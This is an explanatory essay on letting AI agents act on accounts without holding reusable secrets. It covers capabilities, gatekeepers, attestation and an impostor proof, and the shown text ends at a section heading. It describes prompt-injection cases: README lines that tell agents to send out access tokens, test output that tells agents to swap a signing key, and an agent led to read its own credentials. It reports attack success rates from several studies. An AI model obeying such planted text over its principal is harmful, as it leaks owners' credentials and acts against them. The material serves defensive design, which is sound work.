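# Can an AI agent be given authority without being given a secret?

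## What it means to give an agent authority, a credential or a secret

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task by choosing and using tools to run commands, edit files, call web services or send mail. Much of this work takes place on somebody's account, and services give access to whoever presents the right password, token or key. People therefore usually let an agent act for them by giving it one of these. This is simple and it works, but anyone else who gets a copy can use the account too.

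Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and push the fix to her repository on GitHub, a code-hosting service. GitHub only accepts pushes from people it recognizes, so she creates a personal access token, a string of characters that GitHub accepts in place of a password, and puts it where the agent can use it. Somebody else has added a few lines to the repository's README telling AI agents to send any access token they can find to an outside web address. The agent reads the README and sends the token, and it may also fix the bug. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how agents use their owners' secrets, opens with a similar case, in which a doctored README gets an agent with a GitHub token to push code to a public repository.

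The developer is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts and to whom its acts may later be attributed. The agent is the AI system that chooses and requests actions on her behalf. GitHub is the target service, the system that finally carries out the action. When the developer asked for the fix, she gave the agent authority, a grant that entitles it to have certain actions carried out for her, in this case one push to one repository. She also gave it power by handing over the token. Power is the ability to make a system carry out an action, whether or not anyone has authorised that action.

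The developer's token is both a secret and a credential. A secret is information whose usefulness depends on others not knowing it. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof that a request may proceed. Some credentials don't need to be hidden. If an office printer accepts every job that comes from a machine on the office network, the machine's place on the network is its credential. The developer's token must be kept secret because it is a bearer credential, which works for anyone who holds a copy. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for such tokens, defines them the same way.

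What the stranger can do with the copy depends on the token's permissions. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token has the same abilities as its owner, subject to any limits she sets when she creates it. The developer wanted only one push, but unless she limited the token, the stranger can now push to every repository that she can.

### Signatures, hashes and certificates

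The holder of a bearer credential proves something by showing it, and whoever sees it can show it too. A public-key signature instead lets the signer prove that she has a key without revealing it. She generates a pair of linked numbers, a private key *sk*, which she keeps, and a public key *pk*, which she can publish. From *sk* and a message *m* she computes a signature σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone with *pk* can then run a check, Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which succeeds only if σ came from that exact message and the matching private key. Cryptographers require that an attacker who has collected valid signatures on any messages he likes still be unable, with any realistic amount of computing, to produce a valid signature on a new one. The private key is still a secret, and a thief who copies it can sign as well as she can. An eavesdropper can also resend a signed message, which will pass the check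 again, so many services require the signer to include something fresh, such as a random number that the service has just issued and will accept only once.

A hash function turns a message of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. It needs no key, so anyone can compute it. The same input always gives the same output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same output, though such pairs must exist because there are more possible messages than 256-bit strings. A hash can therefore stand in for a document. If the developer signs the hash of "push commit X to branch Y", she commits herself only to the exact bytes that encode that request. Yu and colleagues point out that if the software can encode two different requests as the same bytes, an attacker can swap one for the other, however strong the hash.

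A public key is a number that doesn't identify its holder, so a certificate links the key to a name. An issuer that others already trust, called a certificate authority, signs a short document stating that the key *pk* belongs to a named holder until a given date. A service that has the issuer's public key can check the certificate and then treat signatures that verify under *pk* as the holder's. Certificates are public, and a thief who copies one still can't sign as the holder without the private key. A certificate is only as reliable as the issuer's check of who holds the key.

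### Authority and power

The stranger with the stolen token has the power to push code to the developer's repositories but not the authority, because nobody entitled him to do it. An employee whose manager has told her to pay an invoice has the authority to pay it, but she lacks the power until her bank login arrives.

The difference between authority and a credential is easy to miss in software because the target service usually checks only the credential. GitHub, for example, checks the token but has no record of what the developer asked for. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes the two and gives examples in which every credential is valid but some of the acts are unauthorized. In one example, which involves no theft, a user permits an agent to send a particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, but then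 issues the agent a credential that permits sending mail, so the mail service can validate the credential and still deliver the summary to Bob. In another, an agent permitted to buy one item passes the job to two others, each permitted to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two items.

The coding agent was already in this position before it opened the README. It had authority to make one push, but holding the token gave it power over everything the token could be used to access.

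An agent needs both authority and power to be useful. Can it have both without the secret? Researchers on mobile agents, programs sent to run on other people's machines, were asking a similar question in the 1990s. The answer depends on what "without the secret" means, and it can mean at least three different things.

On the weak reading, the agent holds none of the principal's keys but may hold its own. For example, the developer could give the agent a separate GitHub account that can push to the one repository. The README attack would then expose the agent's key, which a thief could use until somebody revoked it, but the developer's own token would stay safe.

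On the middle reading, the agent holds nothing reusable that the target service accepts. For example, the agent might send its push without a token to a separate program, which adds the token and forwards the request to GitHub. Someone who copied everything the agent has would then find nothing that GitHub will keep accepting. This standard is close to requiring that the agent lack what Yu and colleagues call reusable authority, which is the ability to cause more than one operation at the target service by holding either the secret or anything derived from it that the service accepts. An agent that trades the developer's password for a session token that lasts all afternoon fails this standard, because the token is derived from the password and can be used repeatedly.

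On the strong reading, the agent holds no secret at all, neither a key of its own nor a session token that identifies it to the forwarding program. Anyone could read everything the agent knows without gaining any power. Either something other than the agent's knowledge must therefore distinguish its requests from a stranger's, or a stranger must gain nothing by copying them.

An agent can satisfy one reading and fail a stricter one. The agent with its own GitHub account satisfies the weak reading but fails the middle one, because GitHub accepts its key repeatedly. The agent behind a forwarding program satisfies the middle reading, but it fails the strong one if it identifies itself to that program with a secret session token.

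### Where the secret can sit

Saying that an agent "holds" a secret is vague unless we specify where the secret is. An agent system has a model, which works from text called its context: the instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has read, and the output of its commands. The system also has a sandbox, an enclosed computing environment where code the model writes can run, and a harness, the program that calls the model in a loop and passes its tool requests to whatever carries them out. It may also rely on a separate service that none of these can inspect.

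The context is the worst place for a secret. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces what happens after a user pastes a key into a chat. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes a vault for such keys, so they have a commercial interest, but this part of their argument does not depend on the product. Copies of the key end up in the conversation history, the execution logs, the agent's long-term memory, the code it generates and the error messages from that code. Most of these are systems built to retain and retrieve data, and deleting the original message does little about the copies. Clicking "don't ask again" can also create a copy. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* describes how one coding agent saves an approved command to a settings file, including any password in the command.

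A more careful developer keeps the token out of the conversation and stores it in the sandbox, as an environment variable or in a configuration file. This prevents casual copying, but an agent that can run commands can still read the variable or the file. GitHub's *Under the hood* describes this as the default on the company's automation service, where every process on the virtual machine can read such variables and files. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports the same weakness in an early design of its hosted agents in *Scaling Managed Agents*. The code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to persuade Claude to read its own environment. The attacker could then use the tokens to start new sessions without the original restrictions.

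Anthropic's remedy was to move credentials out of the sandbox's reach. For tools that connect to outside services, a vault stores the tokens and a proxy, an intermediary program, uses them, and the harness never learns them either. (For Git, the engineers wire the repository's token into the sandbox's Git configuration when the sandbox starts. They write that the agent never handles it, though they do not explain what keeps code in the sandbox from reading it.)

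Yu and colleagues' definition of an agent gives a reason to keep tokens out of the harness, even though the harness is ordinary software and not a model. They count as part of the agent every component whose behaviour the model's output can steer, including the program that schedules tool calls, the clients that make them and any memory the agent can see. The context, the sandbox and a typical harness are therefore all inside the agent, and moving a token from one to another leaves it there. The agent can safely hold a name for the token instead, because the name alone gives a thief no authority. The agent writes something like "use the developer's GitHub credential" where the token would go, and a component outside the agent substitutes the token.

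### Text that turns into instructions

All of this matters more for agents than for older programs. A backup script may hold a password for years and read millions of files, but unless the script has a bug, nothing written in those files will make it send the password to a stranger. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in the agent's input that makes it follow the attacker instead of its principal. The example in Anthropic's *Secure deployment*, a guide for users of its coding agent, is again a README containing unusual instructions.

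Developers have tried to stop prompt injection by training models to rank instructions above data, marking data as data, and detecting attacks before the model reads them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), says all such measures try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one. In SQL injection, an older attack, a database runs a visitor's input as a command, and programmers can prevent this by passing commands and data separately. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's view that prompt injection may never be fixed as completely. Somebody may therefore be able to induce an agent to disclose anything it can read.

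Head Topics' *GitHubに「人には見えない隠し文字」 小型AIの操作狙うものも……1億4500万件を調査*, a Japanese news summary of a study by researchers at the security firm Radware and the Technion, reports 43 malicious texts hidden in GitHub discussions and code submissions. Stealing credentials was the most common aim, at 44%. When the researchers tried the 43 attacks on five models, four never complied, and the fifth, a small, fast one, complied with eight.

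These were only attacks that happened to be available, however, and a determined attacker can do better. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran eleven attack scenarios against live GitHub workflows in which an outsider's contribution triggers an AI agent without anyone's approval. They tested agents from four providers, and at least one high-severity attack succeeded against each provider's agent. They also compared the live results with simulated tests. Of 69 possible routes of attack, 14 succeeded on the live system. One well-known simulator classed 10 of those 14 as safe, and two others missed all 14, largely because the simulated machines lacked the real credentials present on the live ones. Testing only whether the model could be tricked would have missed most of the danger, which came from what the surrounding system let the agent access.

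The prevailing arrangement, which Yu and colleagues call "authorization by exposure", enables an action by placing a reusable secret, or something reusable derived from it, inside the agent's runtime. The developer meant to authorize one push, but the token she had to provide permits every push and works for anyone who has it. Exposure also means the damage can last longer. The planted lines affect the agent only while it is working from them, but the token, once sent, works from any machine until the developer finds out and revokes it, even if the agent is switched off and the README has been repaired. If the agent had never held the token, the same lines could still have led it to push bad code that afternoon, but they could not have enabled a stranger to push more the following week.

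## How a program can hold authority without knowing anything secret

Ordinary programs satisfy the strong reading, in which the agent holds no secret at all, whenever they read a file that is already open.

### How a program uses an open file

On Unix and its relatives, which include Linux and macOS, a program can't read the disk directly. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs the other programs and controls the hardware. For a file called `notes.txt`, the steps are:

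1. The program asks the kernel to open `notes.txt` for reading.
2. The kernel checks whether the user whose account the program runs under may read that file.
3. If so, the kernel adds an entry for the file to a table that it keeps for this process (one running copy of a program). It returns the entry's position in the table, say 3. This number is the file descriptor.
4. The program asks the kernel to read from descriptor 3. The kernel looks up entry 3 in that process's table, finds the file and returns its contents.

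The descriptor number 3 doesn't need to be secret. A hostile program on the same machine can try to read from descriptor 3, but the kernel will look up the number in that program's own table, where entry 3 may be empty or lead to some other file. The tables sit in the kernel's memory, where ordinary programs can't write, so a program can't forge an entry. The arrangement depends on this write protection and would work just as well if everybody could read the tables.

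A process can also receive a descriptor for a file that it never opened. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro (2003) compare two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the shell (the program that runs typed commands) passes two names to the program `cp`. Since `cp` must open the files itself, it has to be able to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and starts the program `cat` with the two descriptors, which are all `cat` needs. Today's systems still run `cat` with the user's full access, so the example shows only that `cat` could work without it. A coding agent that receives the developer's whole account and the name of a repository is like `cp`. If it received only an open connection to that repository, it would be like `cat` running with just its two descriptors.

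Miller and Shapiro trace this way of working to a design that Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT published in 1966, for computers that ran many people's programs at once. The system kept a list for each computation. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a section of memory, and recorded what the computation could do with it, for example read it but not write to it. A program used an entry by giving its position on the list. Dennis and Van Horn called the entries capabilities, and in computer security a capability is still an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. The term does not refer to a program's skill. *Capability Based Computer Systems* (Levy, 1984) reports that a few slightly older machines, including the Burroughs B5000, already had similar ways of addressing memory.

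KeyKOS, an operating system in commercial use from 1983, kept capabilities separate from data. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues, 1986) explains that some blocks of storage held only data and others held only capabilities, and that programs could read and write only the data. A program referred to its capabilities by slot number, and the kernel handled the capabilities themselves. Because the program never had a capability's bits, it could not print them or write them to a log, but it could still pass capabilities to another program, up to four in a message.

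### Access lists, rows, keys and objects

People have used the word "capability" for several different arrangements, and some of them involve secrets. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes four models. Two of them store a grid that has a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each resource, and the permitted kinds of access in the cells. Storing the grid by column gives the access lists that most file systems use, and storing it by row gives lists like those of Dennis and Van Horn. The other two models concern what a subject holds and how it can pass that on.

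| Model | Where the permission sits | How a program uses it | How a program passes it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access lists as columns | In a list kept with each resource | It names the resource, and the system checks the list | Somebody with the right to edit the list adds an entry |
| Capabilities as rows | In a list kept for each subject | It asks for access, without having to choose a permission | The model doesn't specify |
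| Capabilities as keys | In a key that the subject holds | It chooses a key and a lock | It gives a copy of the key to anyone |
| Object capabilities | In a reference that the subject holds | It sends a message along the reference | It sends the reference to something it can already reach |

Miller and colleagues argue that systems based on the row and column models differ in how permissions change. Many writers have treated the models as equivalent because both record the same grid, but the grid shows permissions only at one moment. The systems also differ in how a program refers to things. With access lists, a program names a file in one way and gets its permission in another, whereas a capability can both identify the file and give permission to use it.

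These writers use "authority" to mean what is in effect power. Miller and colleagues define it as a subject's ability to access a resource, so a program that received a capability by mistake would have authority in their sense, even though nobody had entitled it to anything. Their work therefore shows how a program can have power without a secret. Whether the program also has a grant from its principal depends on how it got the capability. In the `cat` command, the user gives the program both by typing `< foo.txt`, which entitles it to read the file and makes it able to.

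The keys model is the only one of the four that defines permission as something the holder can copy and give to anyone. People often complain that capabilities can't be revoked or kept from spreading, which is true of keys but not of object capabilities. Even the keys model doesn't require a secret, because it assumes that nobody can forge or steal a key. Secrecy becomes necessary when a designer makes the key out of data.

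### Password capabilities

In a password capability system, the capability is a long random number, and anyone who knows the number has the permission. Miller and colleagues give the example of Amoeba, an operating system that ran across several computers. If such a number has 128 bits, an attacker making a trillion guesses a second would need about five billion billion years on average to find it, but an attacker who sees it once can use it without guessing. The bearer tokens of the OAuth standard, which work like the developer's GitHub token, have the same weakness. Karp (2026) groups them with password capabilities in *Comparing capability systems*, a mailing-list discussion.

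Miller and Shapiro describe access to data as "knowledge limited rather than permission limited". If a program can work out a number, whether it is 3 or somebody's private key, no kernel can stop it from having that number. But knowing a descriptor is harmless because the number itself doesn't give access.

W. E. Boebert's 1984 argument shows what goes wrong when programs can pass capabilities around as data. He imagined a computer with a low and a high level of secrecy. Bob, a program at the high level, may read low-level storage but must not write to it, in case he leaks something. Alice, a program at the low level, has a capability to write to that storage. If Alice writes the capability into the storage, Bob can read it and use it to copy secrets down to the low level. Boebert concluded that no unmodified capability system could enforce the rule against such writes. Miller and colleagues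 answer that the attack works only if permission to read data is also permission to read capabilities, which isn't the case in KeyKOS and most other capability systems. The README attack on the coding agent exploits the same weakness, since the developer's token is text and the agent can send it anywhere it can send text.

The division between keys and object capabilities is less tidy in practice than in the table. Miller and colleagues count one password capability system, from 1986, among the object-capability systems because its designers found a way to control how its passwords spread. In Karp's discussion, Mark Miller separates the access model from the technology that implements it. The object-capability model requires references that nobody can forge, but it doesn't specify how to provide them. A kernel can keep them in a protected table, and a programming language can prevent code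 from inventing them. Between machines, designers have used cryptographic protocols, which rely on secret keys. The protected table is therefore the proof that a program can do without a secret, and a system described as using "capabilities" may still depend on one.

### Giving access and taking it back

Handing out an open file is useful to a cautious principal only if she can later end the access. A program that holds a capability keeps it, and not even the creator of the resource can take it away. Miller and colleagues show how to end the program's access anyway, using a method David Redell described in 1974.

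Suppose a program called Alice can use another program, Carol. Alice can give a third program, Bob, temporary access to Carol by creating two linked objects, F and R. F passes every message it receives to R, and R passes the message to Carol. Alice gives Bob a reference to F and keeps the reference to R. Bob can now use F as if it were Carol. When Alice tells R to stop, R drops its reference to Carol. Bob still has F, but his messages no longer reach Carol. If Bob has passed F to a fourth program, Ted, then Ted loses access at the same moment, because neither Bob nor Ted ever had a direct reference to Carol.

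This works because F and R are programs that can both hold capabilities and receive messages. In the keys model, a lock can't hold keys, so Alice can't build a new lock that sits in front of Carol's. With F and R, Alice needs no administrator's help, and nothing has to stay hidden from Bob.

A forwarder can filter requests as well as be switched off. Miller and Shapiro treat read-only access to a file as access to a second object that answers queries and ignores everything else. The developer could put a small program between the agent and her repository that passes on only pushes to one branch, and switch it off in the evening. Karp calls such go-betweens caretakers and notes that they use resources and can fail. He also says it is hard to know beforehand which ones an AI agent will need, because the agent works out its plan as it goes, but that the agent might be able to write any caretaker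 it needs.

### The argument, premise by premise

The open file supports a general argument:

1. A system carries out an action when a gatekeeper, such as the kernel, accepts a request for it.
2. To accept some requests and refuse others, the gatekeeper must be able to tell them apart.
3. The difference can lie in the channel by which a request arrives, and need not lie in anything the request contains.
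4. So the requester need not know anything secret.

A gatekeeper controls a program's actions only if the program has no way around it. If a program could write to the disk directly, the kernel's tables would protect nothing. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, and systems for AI agents often meet it only partly.

A selective gatekeeper seems to need a way to tell requests apart, but it doesn't need to know who made them. In KeyKOS, the kernel delivers a call because the caller holds the right capability, and the program that receives the call cannot find out who made it. This is enough to control access, but it doesn't help anyone who later wants to know who was responsible.

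This approach depends mostly on the channel a request arrives through. On one machine, the kernel runs every process, so it can tell from its own records which one is making a request, without relying on anything the process sends. This doesn't work on an open network, where a stranger can send the same bytes from another machine. Even on one machine, the channel identifies the process but not where the idea for the request came from. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) points out that an agent gives everything it reads equal standing when it plans. A push that the README suggested therefore arrives through the same channel as one the developer wanted.

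The conclusion applies only to the requester. The user probably typed a password to log in before the shell could open any files, so the channel's history may include a secret. But the shell doesn't pass the password to `cat`, so someone who copied all of `cat`'s memory couldn't use it to log in.

This arrangement only moves the trust from the program to the gatekeeper, and an attacker who takes over the kernel gets everything. But the developer already trusted the kernel, since it can read any token in a process's memory. Giving the agent a token means trusting the agent too, and every log and file the token might end up in. The kernel is also conventional software that doesn't follow instructions it finds in a README, and people can try to keep it small. In 1986 the code that KeyKOS relied on for security came to 25,000 lines of kernel and 25,000 lines outside it. That much code can still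 contain serious mistakes, and a mistake in the gatekeeper exposes every program that depends on it. Moving the trust is a bigger concern when the gatekeeper is a new party, such as a company that hosts the agent, because the developer then has to trust somebody she didn't have to trust before.

### Capabilities for coding agents

Researchers have begun to build such gatekeepers for AI agents. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, which controls what each of several cooperating agents can do on a developer's machine. In the paper's main example, a developer asks the agents to fix some failing tests. A runner agent runs the tests, and a patcher agent edits the code. An attacker has planted a message in the test output telling any agent that reads it to replace a signing key in an ordinary source file with one the attacker knows. A filter that looks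 for dangerous commands would not flag this edit.

CapScope sets the permissions before any agent reads the project's contents. A separate call to a language model receives only the developer's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary code checks the prediction and fixes it as an upper limit for the whole task. Each agent then gets its own list of capabilities, which the harness stores outside the model's context.

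A capability is a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is a kind of action (reading, writing or running a command) and φ is a test, such as whether a file is in the folder `src`. The harness carries out a request only if the requesting agent's list contains a capability of the right kind whose test the request passes. One agent can request capabilities for another, but the harness grants (*e*, φ′) only if the upper limit contains a capability (*e*, φ) where everything that passes φ′ also passes φ. The runner's list has no capability to write, so if the planted message leads it to request the edit, the harness refuses. Knowing exactly what is on the patcher's list would not help the runner, because the harness checks the list of the agent making the request.

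Bouras and colleagues tested this in 300 runs, using five small Python repairs, five places to plant an attack and one model, qwen3.5-flash. The planted action succeeded in 47 of 75 runs with no restrictions, and in 46 of 75 with a fixed list of forbidden operations. A policy tailored to the task but shared by all the agents reduced this to 33, and CapScope reduced it to 3. The shared policy had to allow edits because the patcher needed them, so the runner could make them too. The attack still led the model to request the planted action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, and the protection came from the harness's refusals.

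Agents finished slightly fewer repairs under CapScope than with no restrictions, 68 of 75 against 72, but the average run took 316 seconds instead of 145. All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, an instruction file that the agent loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues trace such failures to permissions that were wider than the subtask needed and to planted text that influenced which permissions one agent requested for another.

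The experiment is small, and CapScope doesn't check everything, because the test program that the runner may use also loads the project's own code, which can then act without being checked. Bouras and colleagues call CapScope a reference monitor, a component that checks every request, rather than an object-capability system, because the model still refers to files by name and a separate list determines what happens. That puts it nearest to the rows model. CapScope still supports the argument, because file names aren't secret and an agent gains nothing by learning another agent's permissions. However, getting the developer's code onto GitHub would still require something that GitHub accepts.

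### Objects in place of keys

Cloudflare, which runs other people's programs on its network, has a commercial system that comes closer to object capabilities. *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers* (Varda, 2025) announced it in September 2025 as capability-based, and *Code Mode* (Varda and Pai) explains how it works for AI agents. The model writes a short program, which Cloudflare runs in a sandbox with no general internet access. The program receives live objects called bindings, where a program would usually receive keys as strings of text. When the program calls a method on a binding, the call goes to a supervisor outside the sandbox, which holds the access tokens, adds them to the request and sends it on.

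Cloudflare's developer guide *Bindings* gives the example of an agent that posts to a chat room. The developer creates an object that contains the room's name, the chat service's key and the sender name for the messages. The agent's code receives a reference to the object and can call one method, `post`, with the text of a message. It can't pick another room, read the key or change the sender name. According to the guide, these references have no global identifier and can't be forged, so code can get one only by being given it. Like the descriptor, a reference means nothing outside the sandbox that received it.

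Cloudflare wrote in an earlier post that the bindings of the time "cannot really be called object capabilities", since one program had no way to pass a binding to another. According to the post, a binding to Cloudflare's data store does contain a secret, the key that encrypts the data, but neither the program nor the customer can see it. A stolen key would not be useful on its own, because customers cannot submit a raw key. They give the data store's public identifier, and Cloudflare checks that the store belongs to their account.

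Varda and Pai claim that, with bindings, the AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". This is Cloudflare's account of its own product, but the claim follows from the design if only the supervisor holds the keys and no tool returns one in its output. It doesn't cover a key that a user pastes into the chat.

The supervisor can recognise the agent's code because Cloudflare runs both. Agents that work between companies have no such shared operator. Karp belongs to a standards group that is writing rules for how AI agents delegate permissions to one another. He reports that the group has chosen capabilities but can't use the versions that depend on a kernel, special hardware or a single machine. He expects it to settle on digital certificates.

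## What must still tell the agent apart from an impostor

Separate companies don't share a kernel that could show a service where a request came from. A short proof shows that if the agent has no secret, the service needs some other way to recognise it.

### The proof

Let *k* stand for everything the agent knows when it first contacts the service, including its program, its instructions, its memory and any files it can read. The agent works out each message from *k*, from the exchange so far, and from any random numbers it draws along the way. Now suppose that an impostor contacts the service instead, and that:

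1. The impostor knows *k*.
2. The impostor can do any computation the agent can, and can draw random numbers in the same way.
3. The impostor's messages reach the service exactly as the agent's would, and the service's replies reach the impostor.

The impostor simply follows the agent's method. Its first message is then any message the agent might have sent, with the same probabilities. The service's reply can depend only on what arrives and on the service's own records and random numbers, so the possible replies also have the same probabilities. The same reasoning applies to each later message and finally to the service's decision:

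Pr(the service accepts the impostor) = Pr(the service accepts the agent)

A service that accepts the agent 99% of the time will also accept the impostor 99% of the time, so it can keep the impostor out only by refusing the agent too. This is true of every protocol, however many messages it uses. The proof doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard or easy, so better cryptography can't change this result.

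For example, generating a key pair on the spot doesn't help the agent. The impostor can generate one too, and the service can't tell which public key is the agent's. The service could set a puzzle that only the agent's model can solve, which would break the second assumption, but then the model's weights would serve as the secret.

### Four ways out

The service can treat the agent and the impostor differently only if one of the assumptions is false. Otherwise, it has to make sure that accepting the impostor does no harm.

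| What protects the service | Example | Does the agent hold a secret? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knows something the impostor doesn't | A password or private key | Yes |
| The agent has a channel the impostor can't use | An entry in a kernel's table, or a private network connection | No |
| A platform or a piece of hardware vouches for the agent | A cloud company that inspects the running program and confirms what it is | Not if the platform keeps its own keys to itself |
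| A copied request does no harm | A request for one payment that the principal has already approved | No |

A secret makes the first assumption false. The third is false if the agent has an exclusive channel, or if a platform vouches for the agent but wouldn't vouch for the impostor. All three can be true when a copied request is harmless. The service then accepts the impostor's copy, but the result is only what the principal asked for.

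A channel keeps out only the impostors that can't get access to it. For example, a private network connection may distinguish the agent's machine from other machines, but it also admits every other program on that machine that can use it.

### What cryptographers proved in the 1990s

Boyd (1993) proved a similar result about setting up secure communication in *Security Architectures Using Formal Methods*. He modelled a communication system as a record of which users know which keys. In this model, a user can authenticate herself if she has a secret or shared key and the recipient has the matching one. Boyd proved that if she starts without any secret or shared key, exchanging keys securely never lets her authenticate herself or lets anyone send her a confidential message.

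One of Boyd's examples is a system that looks safe but fails. Two users, A and B, know the public key of a key management centre but have no keys of their own. Each picks a random key and sends it to the centre, encrypted so that only the centre can read it. The centre then picks a session key and sends each user a copy, encrypted with the random key it received from them. An eavesdropper can't read any of this. But the centre doesn't know who picked the random keys, so A may end up sharing a session key with a stranger who claimed to be B. Boyd's theorem lets us identify the flaw without examining the messages, because A and B had no secret to begin with.

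The theorem covers only keys, so a kernel's table is not a counterexample. Boyd excluded physical channels, such as trusted couriers, from the model and assumed people would use them to hand out the first keys.

A year later, Maurer and Schmid's *A Calculus for Secure Channel Establishment in Open Networks* included such channels. In the paper, a channel is authentic if only one specified sender can put messages into it and the receivers know this. A notice board behind locked glass is authentic because anyone can read it but only the person with the key can post. A channel is confidential if only one specified receiver can take messages out and the senders know this. Cryptography can carry these properties from one channel to another. For example, if the developer gives her public key to a colleague in person, she can later send signed messages over an ordinary network, which then works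 as an authentic channel.

According to Maurer and Schmid, however, cryptography can't create exclusive access or move it from one user to another. They thought this couldn't be proved and took it as an axiom. The proof above establishes a simple case, in which the agent starts with no exclusive knowledge or access.

With this axiom, and assuming that insecure channels are always available, they work out exactly when B can authenticate messages from A. A path of channels, all available beforehand, must connect A to B. On each channel, the party nearer to A must be either the only one who can send or the only one who can receive. Being the only receiver is enough because the other party can send it a secret key, which it can then use to authenticate its own messages. B must also trust every party in between, since any of them could misreport where a message came from. A doesn't have to trust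 them for this purpose, because B is the one they would mislead.

Suppose the coding agent sends its push through a custodian, a program outside its reach that holds the developer's GitHub token. The kernel lets only the agent's process write to the custodian, and the token identifies the custodian to GitHub. The agent needs no secret because the kernel already keeps other programs from writing to the custodian. If the custodian also accepted requests from another program, GitHub could not distinguish that program's requests from the agent's.

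### Channels that speak for somebody

Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, describe a working system they built at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, in which most programs are in the same position as the agent here. The paper treats a channel as a source of requests in its own right. A computer receives requests only from channels, such as a keyboard cable, a network address or an encryption key, and never directly from people. A service must therefore decide whom a channel speaks for. Channel C speaks for user A if the service may treat every message on C as though A had said it. The service should believe that C speaks for A only if A, or someone who already speaks for A, has said so.

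This framework lets a service reason about a password, a key and a cable in the same way. The reason to believe that only A can use the channel varies, however. A key is trusted because A has kept it secret, and a kernel call is trusted because the operating system identifies the process that made it.

In Lampson and colleagues' system, a program that wants to act for a user includes an integer in its message. The integer isn't secret, and another program can send the same one. But the operating system labels every message with the process that sent it, so the same integer from another process is a different channel, which carries nobody's authority unless someone has granted it. Between machines, the operating systems encrypt traffic with a key they share, and all the processes on a machine use that connection. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues,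 1994) describes the component that manages credentials and secure channels so that applications don't have to.

The user needs her own key only when she logs in, to sign a statement that her workstation may act for her. The workstation creates a temporary key for the session and deletes it when she logs out. It can then no longer renew its permission, which expires within 30 minutes. An accounting program that she starts during the session can read her files on a distant server, which identifies the request as coming from that program, on that workstation, for that user. The program never handles her key, the session key or the machine's key. This meets the strong reading across a network, but only because both machines run an operating system that the server trusts to label messages correctly.

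### Inspecting the program instead of asking it for a password

Large companies now run thousands of programs on rented machines, and programs start and stop too often for anyone to hand each one a password. Workload attestation is a way for the platform to inspect a running program, or workload, and give it an identity based on what it finds. A widely used open standard for this is SPIFFE, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes the process on Amazon's cloud. (SPIRE's local component is officially an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI, so it is called a daemon here, the usual word for a program that runs in the background.)

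1. An administrator registers each program with a central server, listing the properties it must have, such as the user account it runs under and its location on disk.
2. When a machine starts, its daemon gets an identity document from Amazon and passes it to the server. The server checks with Amazon that the document is valid, then issues the daemon a certificate.
3. The daemon obtains certificates for the programs registered to its machine and stores them.
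4. A program connects to the daemon through a local socket, a connection that works only within the machine, and requests its identity.
5. The daemon asks the kernel which process is at the other end and looks up that process's properties.
6. If they match a registration, the daemon gives the program its certificate.

In SPIFFE, a program's request for a certificate has no fields, so nothing in it can identify the program. SPIFFE forbids the daemon to demand a secret from a new program, which is expected to have none, and requires the daemon to identify the program without its active help. An impostor on the same machine can send the same empty message, but the daemon will refuse it because the kernel reports a different process.

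Requests do have to carry a fixed label, which is the same for everyone and printed in the standard. The label is meant to stop an attacker who can trick a program into contacting an address of his choice but can't control the rest of the request. It would do little to protect an AI agent that can run commands, since an attacker who controls the agent can make it add the label.

The agent has no secret until the daemon replies. SPIFFE requires the daemon to send the matching private key, unencrypted, along with the certificate.

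| Key or proof | Who holds it | Can the program read it? |
|---|---|---|
| The key that signs all certificates | The central server | No |
| The proof of the machine's identity | The cloud company, a chip or the daemon | Not if the machine keeps it from other programs |
| The daemon's own private key | The daemon | No |
| The program's private key | The daemon and the program | Yes |

A program can request a signed token instead of a certificate and key, but the token is also a secret. SPIFFE advises avoiding tokens where possible, because someone who intercepts one can use it to impersonate the program.

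The main protection for the program's key is that it expires soon. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, a review by CNCF TAG Security, a security group at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, gives a default lifetime of one hour. A thief can impersonate the program until the key expires. That is still much better than a token that works until somebody notices the theft. But an AI agent that received such a key directly would satisfy only the weak reading. A planted README could get the agent to send the key to a thief, and any service that trusts the certificate would accept the thief for the rest of the hour. The developer could instead register the custodian as the workload, so that only the custodian reads the key, and let the agent reach the custodian through a local socket.

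The inspection also has to be detailed enough to distinguish the harness from the code that the model writes. If both run under the same user account and from the same place, a daemon that checks only these properties will give them the same identity.

### Keys that software can't read

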